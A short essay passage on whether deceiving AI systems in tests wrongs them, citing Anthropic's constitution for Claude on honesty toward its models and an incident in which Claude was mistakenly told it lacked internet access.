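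Giving an AI a false picture may also be unfair to it, though nobody knows whether current AIs have interests that a lie could harm. If they do, lying about an oven temperature is probably a trivial wrong, while staging a threat to an AI's existence may be a serious one. In its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic says it cares about being honest with Claude. It weighs this against the need for artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to create for real, and hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust the company when it counts.

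The false statement about internet access in Anthropic's incidents was an honest mistake, so a promise not to lie would not have prevented them. A promise to mark only verified statements might have, because somebody would have had to test the connection before telling Claude there wasn't one.
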